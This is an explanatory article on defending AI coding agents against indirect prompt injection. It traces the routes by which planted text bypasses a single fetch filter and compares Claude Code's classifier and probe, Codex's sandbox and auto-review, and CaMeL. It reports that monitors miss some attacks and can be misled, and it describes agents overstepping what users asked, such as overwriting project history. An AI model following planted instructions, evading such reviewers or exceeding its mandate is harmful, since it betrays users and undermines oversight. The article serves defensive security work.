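# Single filters and the paths around them in AI agent tool pipelines

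## How untrusted text reaches an agent, and what a single filter assumes

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, requesting an action, reading the result and repeating until it finishes a task. It acts through tools, which are software functions that do things like fetch a web page, run a shell command or open a file. People use agents to repair software, sort email and look things up, and in each case the agent reads text that strangers could have written. Sometimes a stranger plants instructions in that text to make the agent follow them instead of the user's, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. A common defence is a filter on the tool that fetches web pages. Its value depends on how well it recognises planted instructions and on how much of the text the model reads passes through it.

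### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent loop as an exchange of messages. An application sends the model a list of messages and a description of the available tools. Each message has a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person's request, "assistant" for the model's own output, and "tool" for the result of a tool call. The model returns either a reply or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. Because the model cannot run anything itself, the software around it, called the harness, runs the call or refuses it, adds the result to the list, and sends the longer list back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes a final reply.

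*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) calls the harness the natural place to govern what a coding agent does, because the harness performs every effect. The harness also controls what goes into the context, which is all the text the model is given when it chooses its next step. Before each step, the harness turns the list of messages into one long string, so the user's request and a stranger's web page end up in the same context. Role markers label which is which, but nothing in the loop forces the model to act on that distinction.

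### Indirect prompt injection

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority. Whoever writes a web page may decide what it contains, and a tool's provider may decide what data it returns, but neither may redefine the user's task. An injection succeeds when the agent mistakes the right to supply content for the right to change the task.

Untrusted content is text that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered. The term describes where the text came from, not whether it is malicious, and most of it is harmless. Bouras and colleagues count the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted, and everything from the working repository or from command output as untrusted. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) uses an equally broad definition, counting whatever a tool returns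 as untrusted even when the agent had a good reason to call that tool.

Prompt injections work often enough to matter. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public competition with 41 scenarios, covering agents that call business tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers in the competition succeeded against all 13 models. It also introduces a benchmark for agents that work in a terminal, which pairs 40 tasks with 56 attack scenarios. Over 26,220 undefended runs with 19 models, another language model judged that the injection changed the agent's behaviour in 19.6% of runs on average. Automatic checks for concrete traces, such as an altered credentials file, gave 15.4%.

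Those rates come from older models in a bare research harness. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 102 worked again. They also found that GPT-5 followed injections in 26.3% of attacked runs yet completed the user's task in 94.3% of them, so a completed task doesn't show that an agent ignored an injection. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as another prerequisite of the task.

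### One page, many routes

Suppose a user asks an agent to upgrade a library in a software project, and the upgrade notes are on a public wiki page that anyone can edit. The agent has a fetch tool, a shell, and a file reader, and it can start a subagent, a second agent that does part of the task and reports back. The harness runs every fetched page through a filter before the text enters the context. The table lists ordinary ways this page's text can reach the model. The row on stored memory applies only if the harness keeps notes between sessions.

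| Route | How the page's text enters the context | Does it pass the fetch filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch tool | The harness downloads the page and returns its text | Yes |
| Shell download | A command downloads the page and prints it in the terminal | No |
| Saved file | A command saves the page to disk, and the file reader opens it later | No |
| Copy in the project | A contributor pasted the text into a README or a code comment | No |
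| Instruction file | The text sits in a project file that the harness loads automatically | No |
| Program output | A script reads the page and prints part of it in a log or error message | No |
| Subagent's report | A subagent reads the page and repeats its content in a report | The page does, if the subagent used a filtered fetch tool; the report does not |
| Stored memory | The agent writes a note about the page, and the harness loads the note in a later session | The page may have; the note does not |

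An attacker doesn't need to be clever for this to happen. If the fetch tool is slow or blocked, an agent may well download the page through the shell because that works.

The rows for subagents and memory are harder to handle with a single filter. The filter may have checked the original page, but a report or a note is new text that can carry the same instruction in different words. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by restricting what a subagent may return. In one design, a subagent that reads a possibly malicious file can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still cause a wrong answer, but it cannot pass instructions to the agent that sends the email.

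Published lists include more routes than this table. *LivePI* (2026) includes email, group chats, responses from other services and executable files. Nguyen and colleagues track 12 ways an agent reads text in a terminal. In five, the text is there before the agent starts, for example in configuration files or repository metadata, and in the other seven it appears while the agent works, for example in terminal output, logs and compiler errors. They also plant injections in file names, so even listing a directory can bring untrusted text into the context. Text can also affect an action without entering the context if a script stores it in a variable and passes it directly to another tool.

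Engineers call a single place through which all untrusted content is supposed to pass a chokepoint, and any route around it a bypass path. In the wiki example, the fetch tool is meant to be a chokepoint, but content can bypass it. The harness of Nguyen and colleagues has no fetch tool to filter. The agent issues one shell command per turn, and web requests, file reads and package installation all go through the shell.

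### Coverage and detection

Coverage is whether all untrusted text goes through a filter, and detection is whether the filter recognises the harmful text it receives. A classifier's accuracy measures detection but not coverage.

An illustrative sum shows how the two combine. Take 1,000 injections and a filter that detects 95% of those that pass through it, and suppose that 70% do. The filter then receives 700 injections and catches 665. It misses 35, and another 300 never reach it:

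0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665

So a "95%" filter catches 66.5% of injections. Of the 335 per 1,000 that get through, 300 arrive by paths the filter doesn't cover. Money spent on a better classifier for this harness would mostly be wasted, because even a perfect one there would catch only 70% of injections, while the existing one would catch 95% if it covered every path.

The calculation generously assumes that injections are spread evenly over the routes, so that a filter on 70% of the text receives 70% of the injections. Let *p* be the share of injections that arrives by a given route, let *s* be 1 if the route passes through the filter and 0 if it does not, and let *d* be the detection rate. The share caught is *d* times the sum of *p* × *s* over all routes. The harness's designer sets each *s* and the classifier's builder works on *d*, but attackers choose each *p*. The filter catches 95% of injections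 if attackers write only to pages that agents open with the fetch tool, but none if they learn that shell output is unfiltered and put every injection there.

The value of *d* also changes when attackers adapt. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that filters make attacks harder, since the attacker has to deceive both the filter and the agent, but they class filters as heuristics that offer no guarantees.

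Detection can also fail when the filter probably sees all the untrusted text. Nguyen and colleagues tested two classifiers, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, on a subset of attacks that succeeded 58.2% of the time without any defence. The classifiers lowered that rate to 43.8% and 44.0%. Everything the agent read came back through one shell channel, so the attacks probably didn't bypass the classifiers. More likely, the classifiers missed them because both came from chat moderation, where harmful text looks different from an inconspicuous request in a configuration file. Explicitly telling the agent not to follow embedded commands lowered the rate to 14.3%, though for one model it also lowered task completion by 16.9 percentage points.

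### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

The demand for coverage is much older than language models. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The feared attacker was a legitimate user who could write programs. Anderson's panel proposed the concept of a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

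Because the check must always run, any programs a system exempts from it become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements. Anderson's example is the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write data on a device, the program called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the confinement switched off. The supervisor was therefore part of the security apparatus, but with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

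An agent with a filtered fetch tool and an open shell has much the same design. If shell output reaches the model unchecked, the shell and every program it can start must be trustworthy.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the requirement its usual name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. For an agent, start-up includes loading the project file, which the harness does before the first tool call. They also advise scepticism towards systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If a page passes the filter and is saved to a file, somebody may later edit the file, and the earlier result would no longer apply.

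Their principle of fail-safe defaults covers cases the designers forgot. A system should deny access by default and grant it only for stated reasons, because people soon notice when it wrongly refuses access but may not notice when it wrongly allows it. Engineers now say such a system "fails closed." For an agent, this means blocking, or treating as untrusted, anything the harness has no information about.

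Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, argue for applying these ideas directly to agents. Their design separates a long-lived agent that holds the user's personal data from short-lived agents that do individual tasks, and it checks every message between them and every exchange with outside services. The 1975 principle requires checking whether a request has authority, which a computer can look up in a table, but a filter has no such table for deciding whether a paragraph is malicious. Complete mediation can ensure that a filter checks everything, but it doesn't make malicious text any easier to detect.

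### Labels, the lattice and the join

An alternative to detection is to record where text came from instead of judging it. A label is a tag that records whether data is trusted and who may read it. Taint tracking marks data from an untrusted source and passes the mark to everything derived from it. Systems did this before the theory was developed. Saltzer and Schroeder describe one called ADEPT, which tracked the classification of all the data used to create a file and automatically gave the file the highest classification of that data.

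*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) supplied the mathematics for controlling where information may flow. Every object, such as a file or a single program variable, belongs to a security class. A relation between classes defines the permitted flows, and A → B means that information in class A may move into class B. The join operator, now commonly written ⊔, gives the class of anything made from several inputs, so data made from A and B has the class A ⊔ B.

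The join A ⊔ B must satisfy two conditions. First, A and B must both be allowed to flow into it, since otherwise an input could not legally enter its own result. Second, if A and B may each flow into some class C, then A ⊔ B may also flow into C, so the join adds no more restriction than the inputs require. Classes ordered this way form a lattice, in which any two elements have a unique least upper bound. A value computed from several inputs may go to a destination only if the join of all their classes may flow there. Because the flow relation is transitive, a sequence of steps is secure whenever each step is, so a harness can check an agent one step at a time.

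The smallest useful lattice for trust has two labels, trusted and untrusted. The user's request to upgrade the library is trusted, and the wiki page is untrusted. If the agent writes an upgrade plan from both, the plan is untrusted, because the join of the labels is untrusted whenever at least one input is.

The label for permitted readers is a set of people, and Costa and colleagues compute the join of two labels as the overlap between their sets. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a budget, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a contract, then only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of the two. The set shrinks as the label moves up the lattice because higher labels are more restrictive.

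Labels can also miss some flows of information. Denning considered the main difficulty to be detecting every operation that causes information to flow, because some flows happen without any copying. Take the statement "if *a* is 0, set *b* to 0", with *b* starting at some other value. Anyone who looks at *b* afterwards learns whether *a* was 0, even if the assignment never ran. In an agent, simpler failures probably matter more, such as a shell command that copies a file without its label, or a script that merges two documents into an unlabeled third.

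### Checking what comes in and checking what the agent does

A filter checks text as it arrives, but a harness can also check each tool call the model proposes before running it. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* places its check there because teams that build on somebody else's model can change what the model may do but not what it believes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that an input check may reject a familiar injection and let through another with the same meaning. If the gateway that runs the tools enforces a list of permitted tools, no other tool will run, regardless of the input text.

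Bouras and colleagues tested such a check, called CapScope. Before the agent reads any file contents, CapScope uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to decide which files the task may touch and which commands it may run. It does not try to recognise injections. The injected action took place in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the weaker arrangements. The agents still completed 68 of 75 repairs, against 68 to 72 without it. The experiment covered only five small Python tasks, and the check can be bypassed. For example, a permitted test command also runs whatever code the repository contains. CapScope also cannot stop an injection from misusing a permission that the agent needs.

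Information-flow control combines the two kinds of check by using the labels on the data that influenced an action to decide whether the action may proceed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues aim to ensure that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any consequential action. Their patterns for doing this include Dual LLM, in which a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text.

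Dongol proves a result of this kind for agents that fix their plan before they read anything untrusted, which excludes the open loop of the wiki example. If the harness permanently removes every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, then an injection cannot make the agent's messages reveal anything that the plan would not have revealed. The proof assumes that each injection amounts to a single tool call and that secrets do not affect when the model follows an injection. Removing tools makes the agent less useful, since an agent that has to reply to an email after reading it no longer has the tool to send the reply.

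The proof also requires every tool call and every untrusted read to go through the monitor. If the agent reads the wiki page through the shell and nothing marks it as untrusted, the agent keeps the tools it should have lost. The harness could treat all shell output as untrusted, but then an agent that begins by listing a directory loses those tools after its first command.

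## Web fetching and the shell in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can look things up on the web, run shell commands and read files. Anthropic lets text reach its agent by many routes, scans it on arrival and checks what the agent tries to do. OpenAI closes most routes from the internet by default and reviews requests for access beyond that default.

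### Fetching a page and downloading it

According to Anthropic's *How we approach security*, Claude Code's fetch tool reads web pages in a separate context window to keep malicious prompts out of the agent's own context. This makes an injection less direct but doesn't rule it out, because a summary of a web page can carry an instruction, unlike the yes-or-no answer from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' invoice reader.

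The shell command `curl` bypasses the separate window because its output goes straight into the main context. To address this, Anthropic leaves `curl` and the similar command `wget` off the list of commands that Claude Code runs without approval. In Manual mode, where a person approves risky actions, Claude Code prompts for approval before running either one. A user can also forbid both commands, or add a single rule that allows every later `curl` command.

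But the person approves the command before seeing the text it will bring back. Someone who asked for a library upgrade would very likely approve a download of that library's upgrade notes, and the injection would come with them.

Local files face even fewer checks. In Manual mode, Claude Code reads project files and runs a fixed set of read-only commands, such as `ls`, `cat` and `git status`, without asking. A README, a code comment or a previously saved page can therefore enter the context without a permission prompt, even though reading it changes no files. The main safeguard is that Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a codebase the first time it runs there. It saves the answer for that folder and skips the question when it runs non-interactively. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks applies here, because contributors can add text to a project long after the user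 has said they trust it.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes an optional sandbox in which the operating system lets shell commands and any programs they start write only in the working folder and connect only to approved sites. This narrows the shell route, but the proxy that enforces the site limit checks only the site's name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. If a user approves github.com, text from any public repository there can come through. The built-in file tools run outside the sandbox and follow the ordinary permission rules. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code fails open by default, showing a warning and running the commands without it, though administrators can change this.

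### How people use the permission prompts

Manual mode works only if people read the prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. But the same users can say no to Claude Code, and they reject 39% of its plans.

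Users' permission settings are more worrying for coverage. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% with rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers equivalent in practice. A Python script can download a web page as easily as `curl` can, so a rule that allows Python lets the agent fetch pages without the prompt that `curl` triggers. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed entirely.

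### Auto mode, step by step

In auto mode, software handles the approval of actions. Anthropic announced it as the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic said that most Claude apps on those plans would follow within a week. As of August, Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too.

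Claude Code sorts each tool call the agent proposes into one of three tiers. Calls in the first tier run immediately, and include read-only tools, such as file reads and text searches, plus whatever the user's own rules allow. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, including the Python rules above, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules can't be complete.

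The second tier is edits to files inside the project, which also run immediately because the user can review them through version control. The third tier, which goes to a classifier, covers everything else, including shell commands, web fetches, external tools, new subagents and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version) that works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no to whether the call should be blocked, and it is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the call runs. Otherwise, the model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

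When a call is blocked, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is available, it ends the process.

When a call does run, its result goes through one more check before it reaches the context. A detector on Anthropic's servers, which the company calls a probe, scans file reads, web fetches, shell output and responses from external tools for signs of an attempt to take over the agent. If a result looks suspicious, the probe adds a warning to distrust the content and return to the user's request, but it doesn't remove anything, so the agent still reads the suspicious text along with the warning.

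The table applies these checks to the routes in the wiki example.

| Route | Separate context window? | Does the classifier check the action? | Does the probe scan the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shell download | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saved file or README, opened with the file reader | No | No, file reads run at once | Yes |
| Program output | No | Yes, as a shell command | Yes |
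| External tool's response | No | Yes, unless a user's rule allows it | Yes |
| Subagent's report | The subagent has its own context | Yes, when the subagent starts and when it reports back | It scans what the subagent reads |
| Instruction file that the harness loads automatically | No | There is no tool call to check | Not among the four kinds of text Anthropic lists |
| Stored memory that the harness loads automatically | No | There is no tool call to check | Not among the four kinds of text Anthropic lists |

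The probe gives much better coverage than a filter on the fetch tool because it also scans pages the agent downloads with `curl`. Its clearest gap is text that the harness loads before the agent calls any tool.

### What the classifier is allowed to read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code strips out the agent's explanations of its actions, so that a persuasive one can't get a bad action approved. It also strips out all tool results, which Anthropic calls the main defence against injection at this layer. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to do so, the classifier receives that tool call, which the user didn't ask for, but not the file.

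The classifier has fixed instructions for assessing a call. It should judge a command by what it would do, however the agent has wrapped it. A chain of commands counts as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier assesses the script. It should also treat anything the user hasn't asked for as unauthorized, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion. More than twenty default rules specify actions to block, such as disabling logs or running code copied from outside repositories. One of the few exceptions allows the agent to install packages the project already lists.

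By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in. Organisations can add their own servers and services and edit the rules.

Without tool results, the classifier can't always trace where a command's contents came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a query result from one it invented. By contrast, Flowsh, a research system for shell commands, tracks labels on the data itself. Anthropic accepted this limitation partly because the alternatives did worse. When its engineers added the agent's messages and the tool results to the input, the classifier caught fewer overeager actions. When they removed the user's messages and left only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

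The separation doesn't fully protect against injection either, because the main agent still reads the tool results. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that takes over the agent has some chance of also getting a harmful call past the classifier, and gives this as its reason for having the probe.

### What the March figures measure

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, which measured how often the classifier blocks harmless work. The second was 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. For the third, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send private data out, many of them disguised.

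| Test set | What the figure counts | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode tolerable to use, but it also lets more dangerous calls through. On 10,000 harmless calls, it would cut wrong blocks from about 850 to about 40. On the 1,000 synthetic attempts, it raises misses from 18 to 57. Anthropic probably had little choice, since people would go back to switching the checks off if the tool wrongly blocked one call in twelve.

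The 17% is the least certain of the figures because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to have the project's history overwritten.

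None of the three sets contains prompt injections. An agent can be overeager without an attacker, and the synthetic attempts test whether the classifier stops private data from leaving, whatever made the agent try to send it. The post gives no detection rate for the probe, so readers can't tell from its figures what share of injections auto mode stops.

Injections do harm at a rate of roughly *f* × *m*, where *f* is the share of injections that the agent acts on despite any warning from the probe, and *m* is the share of the resulting actions that the permission checks let through. The 5.7% is an estimate of *m* for one kind of harm, sending data out. For an action that never goes to the classifier, such as an edit to a project file, *m* is 1. *f* depends on both the model and the probe, and the March post gives no figure for it.

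### The August tests

The August article reports a direct comparison with human reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding task in a prepared environment. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

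Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own code, so developers at work may well be more careful. But they would have to be several times more careful to close the gap. The study compares two ways of approving commands and doesn't test whether either keeps planted text from influencing the agent.

Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This fits the study, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and users who chose different modes may also do different work.

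Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier more deliberately by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

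Anthropic commissioned the most direct test of injection from another company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and Codex current in mid-July. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But an outside researcher reported successful injections in small trials in August 2026.

The commissioned result is weak evidence about auto mode itself. With the permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the probe and the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The attacks were also tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks tuned against auto mode might succeed more often. The 720 attempts were repeats of 72 scenarios, so even if none succeeded, attacks could still work at least some of the time in up to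 about 4% of similar scenarios.

In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, so the comparison probably leaves out the limits Codex places on its own web search. OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

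### How Codex limits the routes

By default, Codex can't reach most of the internet. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, in which shell commands have no network access by default and can write only inside the workspace. In the wiki example, `curl` fails unless the user approves a request to use the network. A Python script that tries to download the page also fails, because the sandbox confines any program that a command starts. Codex doesn't have to recognise a download command by its name, so this limit is much closer to complete mediation than a rule about `curl` is.

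Users can turn on network access. Commands then have unrestricted access unless the user also enables a separate proxy, which is off by default. The proxy blocks every outside site that the user hasn't listed.

Codex cloud runs tasks in containers that OpenAI manages. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts run first, with full internet access so that they can install the software the project needs. OpenAI then removes any passwords and keys configured for the setup and starts the agent, whose internet access is off by default. An instruction planted in an installed package can still reach the agent, but under the default settings the agent can't send data out over the internet, and it doesn't have the setup passwords or keys.

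A user can give the agent limited internet access by choosing a ready-made list of sites for common software packages. The list restricts which sites the agent can contact, but it includes github.com, npmjs.com and pypi.org, where strangers can publish, so the text the agent reads may still be untrusted. Another setting allows only the types of web request normally used for reading, which makes it harder to send data out but doesn't filter incoming content.

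### Cached, indexed and live search

Codex has a separate web search tool that works even when shell commands have no network access. OpenAI's *Config basics* states that search is on by default for local tasks and runs in cached mode, which returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains. Users can select live mode, which gets current pages from the web, and it becomes the default when Codex has full access to the computer. Full access therefore removes two protections, because it also gives shell commands network access.

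OpenAI added indexed mode to Codex's command-line program on 22 June 2026, in version 0.142.0. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Indexed Web Search* (2026), an independent guide based on OpenAI's release notes and code, searches in this mode are live, but the agent can open a page only if OpenAI's servers approve its address. Users can't add addresses to the approved set, but they can narrow it with their own list of permitted sites. A page then has to pass both checks.

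| Mode | Search results | Pages the agent can open | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | None | None | The user or an administrator selects it |
| Cached | From OpenAI's index | None live; the index supplies the content | By default |
| Indexed | Live | Those that OpenAI's servers approve | The user or an administrator selects it |
| Live | Live | Any page | The user selects it, or gives Codex full access |

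Cached mode can return outdated information. If a library's maintainers released a breaking change yesterday, the index may not include it yet, and an agent upgrading the library could follow outdated notes. Daniel Vaughan recommends indexed mode as the better compromise, but notes that the snippets in live search results can themselves contain injections.

It is less clear how much safety the index adds. Daniel Vaughan describes its contents as "sanitised", but according to OpenAI's documentation, cached results only reduce exposure to injections from arbitrary live pages, and users should still treat them as untrusted. An attacker can't change a page at the moment the agent looks it up, or show the agent a special version. But if somebody edited the wiki page before OpenAI indexed it, the index may well hold the edited text.

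In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) reports that its own staff can use only cached search, the stricter setting. Shell commands can reach a list of expected sites but need approval for unfamiliar ones.

### The text that still gets in

With its default settings, Codex still reads a lot of text that strangers could have written. It opens files in the workspace without asking, including READMEs, code comments and saved copies of web pages. Installed packages include documentation, and OpenAI lists package READMEs and web pages as sources of injections. Codex can also read text from the search index, which contains whatever was on the pages when OpenAI collected them. Turning the network off stops new text from arriving through the shell, but Codex can still read text already on the disk.

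OpenAI's published settings let Codex view GitHub pull requests outside the sandbox without asking, on the grounds that the command only reads. But a pull request contains whatever its author wrote, so the command can also bring in untrusted text, much like `cat` in Claude Code. The rule is reasonable in a company's private repository, where the authors are mostly colleagues. An open-source project that copied it would expose Codex to text from anyone with a GitHub account.

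By default, Codex makes three workspace folders read-only where they exist: `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex`. An agent following an injected instruction therefore can't use an ordinary command to rewrite the settings stored there and influence its next session.

### Reviewing what leaves the sandbox

When Codex needs to go outside the sandbox, it asks the user by default. An optional feature called Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the feature's workload with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user if Auto-review had been off. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask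 the user after the other 3.

On synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injection-prompted actions that would run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, the refusal rate for injections dropped to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues thought most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. These results aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which comes from real incidents.

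Claude Code's classifier never receives tool results, whereas OpenAI sends its reviewer the planned action and recent context, which may include text from a stranger. The context can help the reviewer understand why Codex proposed an action, but planted text in it could also influence the review. In OpenAI's own attack exercises, testers found cases where they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. Auto-review does fail closed, so the action doesn't run if the review crashes, times out or returns something unreadable.

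Auto-review never checks actions that stay inside the sandbox. If a planted instruction in a README leads Codex to change the project's code, the change stays in the workspace and auto-review doesn't examine it. Claude Code's second tier allows the same kind of edit without calling its classifier. In both products, the person who reads the code before it goes into use has to catch a bad change.

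## CaMeL: keeping tool results in a program's variables

Claude Code and Codex let the agent read text that strangers could have written, and then check what the agent does. CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, keeps that text away from the model that chooses the actions. The model writes the whole program before any tool runs, and the tools' results stay in the program's variables. This deals with most of the routes in the wiki example at once, but the model can't revise its plan based on results it never reads.

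### The Dual LLM pattern

CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's idea in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores their results in variables.

Willison's example is a request to summarise the user's latest email. The controller follows the privileged model's instructions to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarise it. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and sends the privileged model only a notice that $VAR2 is ready. The privileged model then outputs "Your latest email, summarized: $VAR2", and the controller inserts the summary when it displays the text to the user. An injection in the email can corrupt the summary,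 but it never reaches the privileged model, which is the one that could delete the user's messages.

The one exception is an answer from a fixed list of categories. The controller can pass it on after checking that it is on the list, as with the invoice reader of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. Free text still has to stay in a variable.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad", mainly because it makes an assistant complicated to build. Any new feature that accidentally passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary on the screen can also contain text meant to trick the user, for example into pasting private data into a stranger's website.

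### Sending Bob a document

The pattern also had a flaw that Willison hadn't noticed. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues pointed it out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL. Willison explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the name and the address, fetch the document and send it. The quarantined model has to read the notes to extract the address, so if someone has planted an instruction there to return a different address, the controller may send the document to a stranger. This can happen even though the privileged model never reads the injection and every step follows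 its plan.

Checking the format of the answer doesn't help much, since the attacker's address is a valid email address too.

Security researchers distinguish control flow, the choice and order of actions, from data flow, the movement of values between them. Dual LLM protects the control flow, but in Bob's case the attacker changes a value without altering the control flow.

### How CaMeL runs a request

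CaMeL replaces the conversation between the privileged model and the controller with a program:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one operation at a time.
3. Where the program needs to extract something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which returns an answer in a format the program specifies.
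4. The interpreter attaches a label to each value, which CaMeL calls a capability. The label records the value's sources and who may read it, and the interpreter carries this information over to any value computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension to CaMeL, the policy is a Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their origins, and then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

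A simplified program for Bob's document might look like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

To trace the labels, suppose everyone at the meeting can read and edit the notes, but only the user and Bob can read the document.

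| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The shared notes file | Everyone at the meeting |
| `name` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `address` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `document` | The user's drive, and the notes that supplied its name | The user and Bob |

The document's label in the last row is a join, so it includes only readers allowed to see both the file and the name used to find it. Those readers are the user and Bob.

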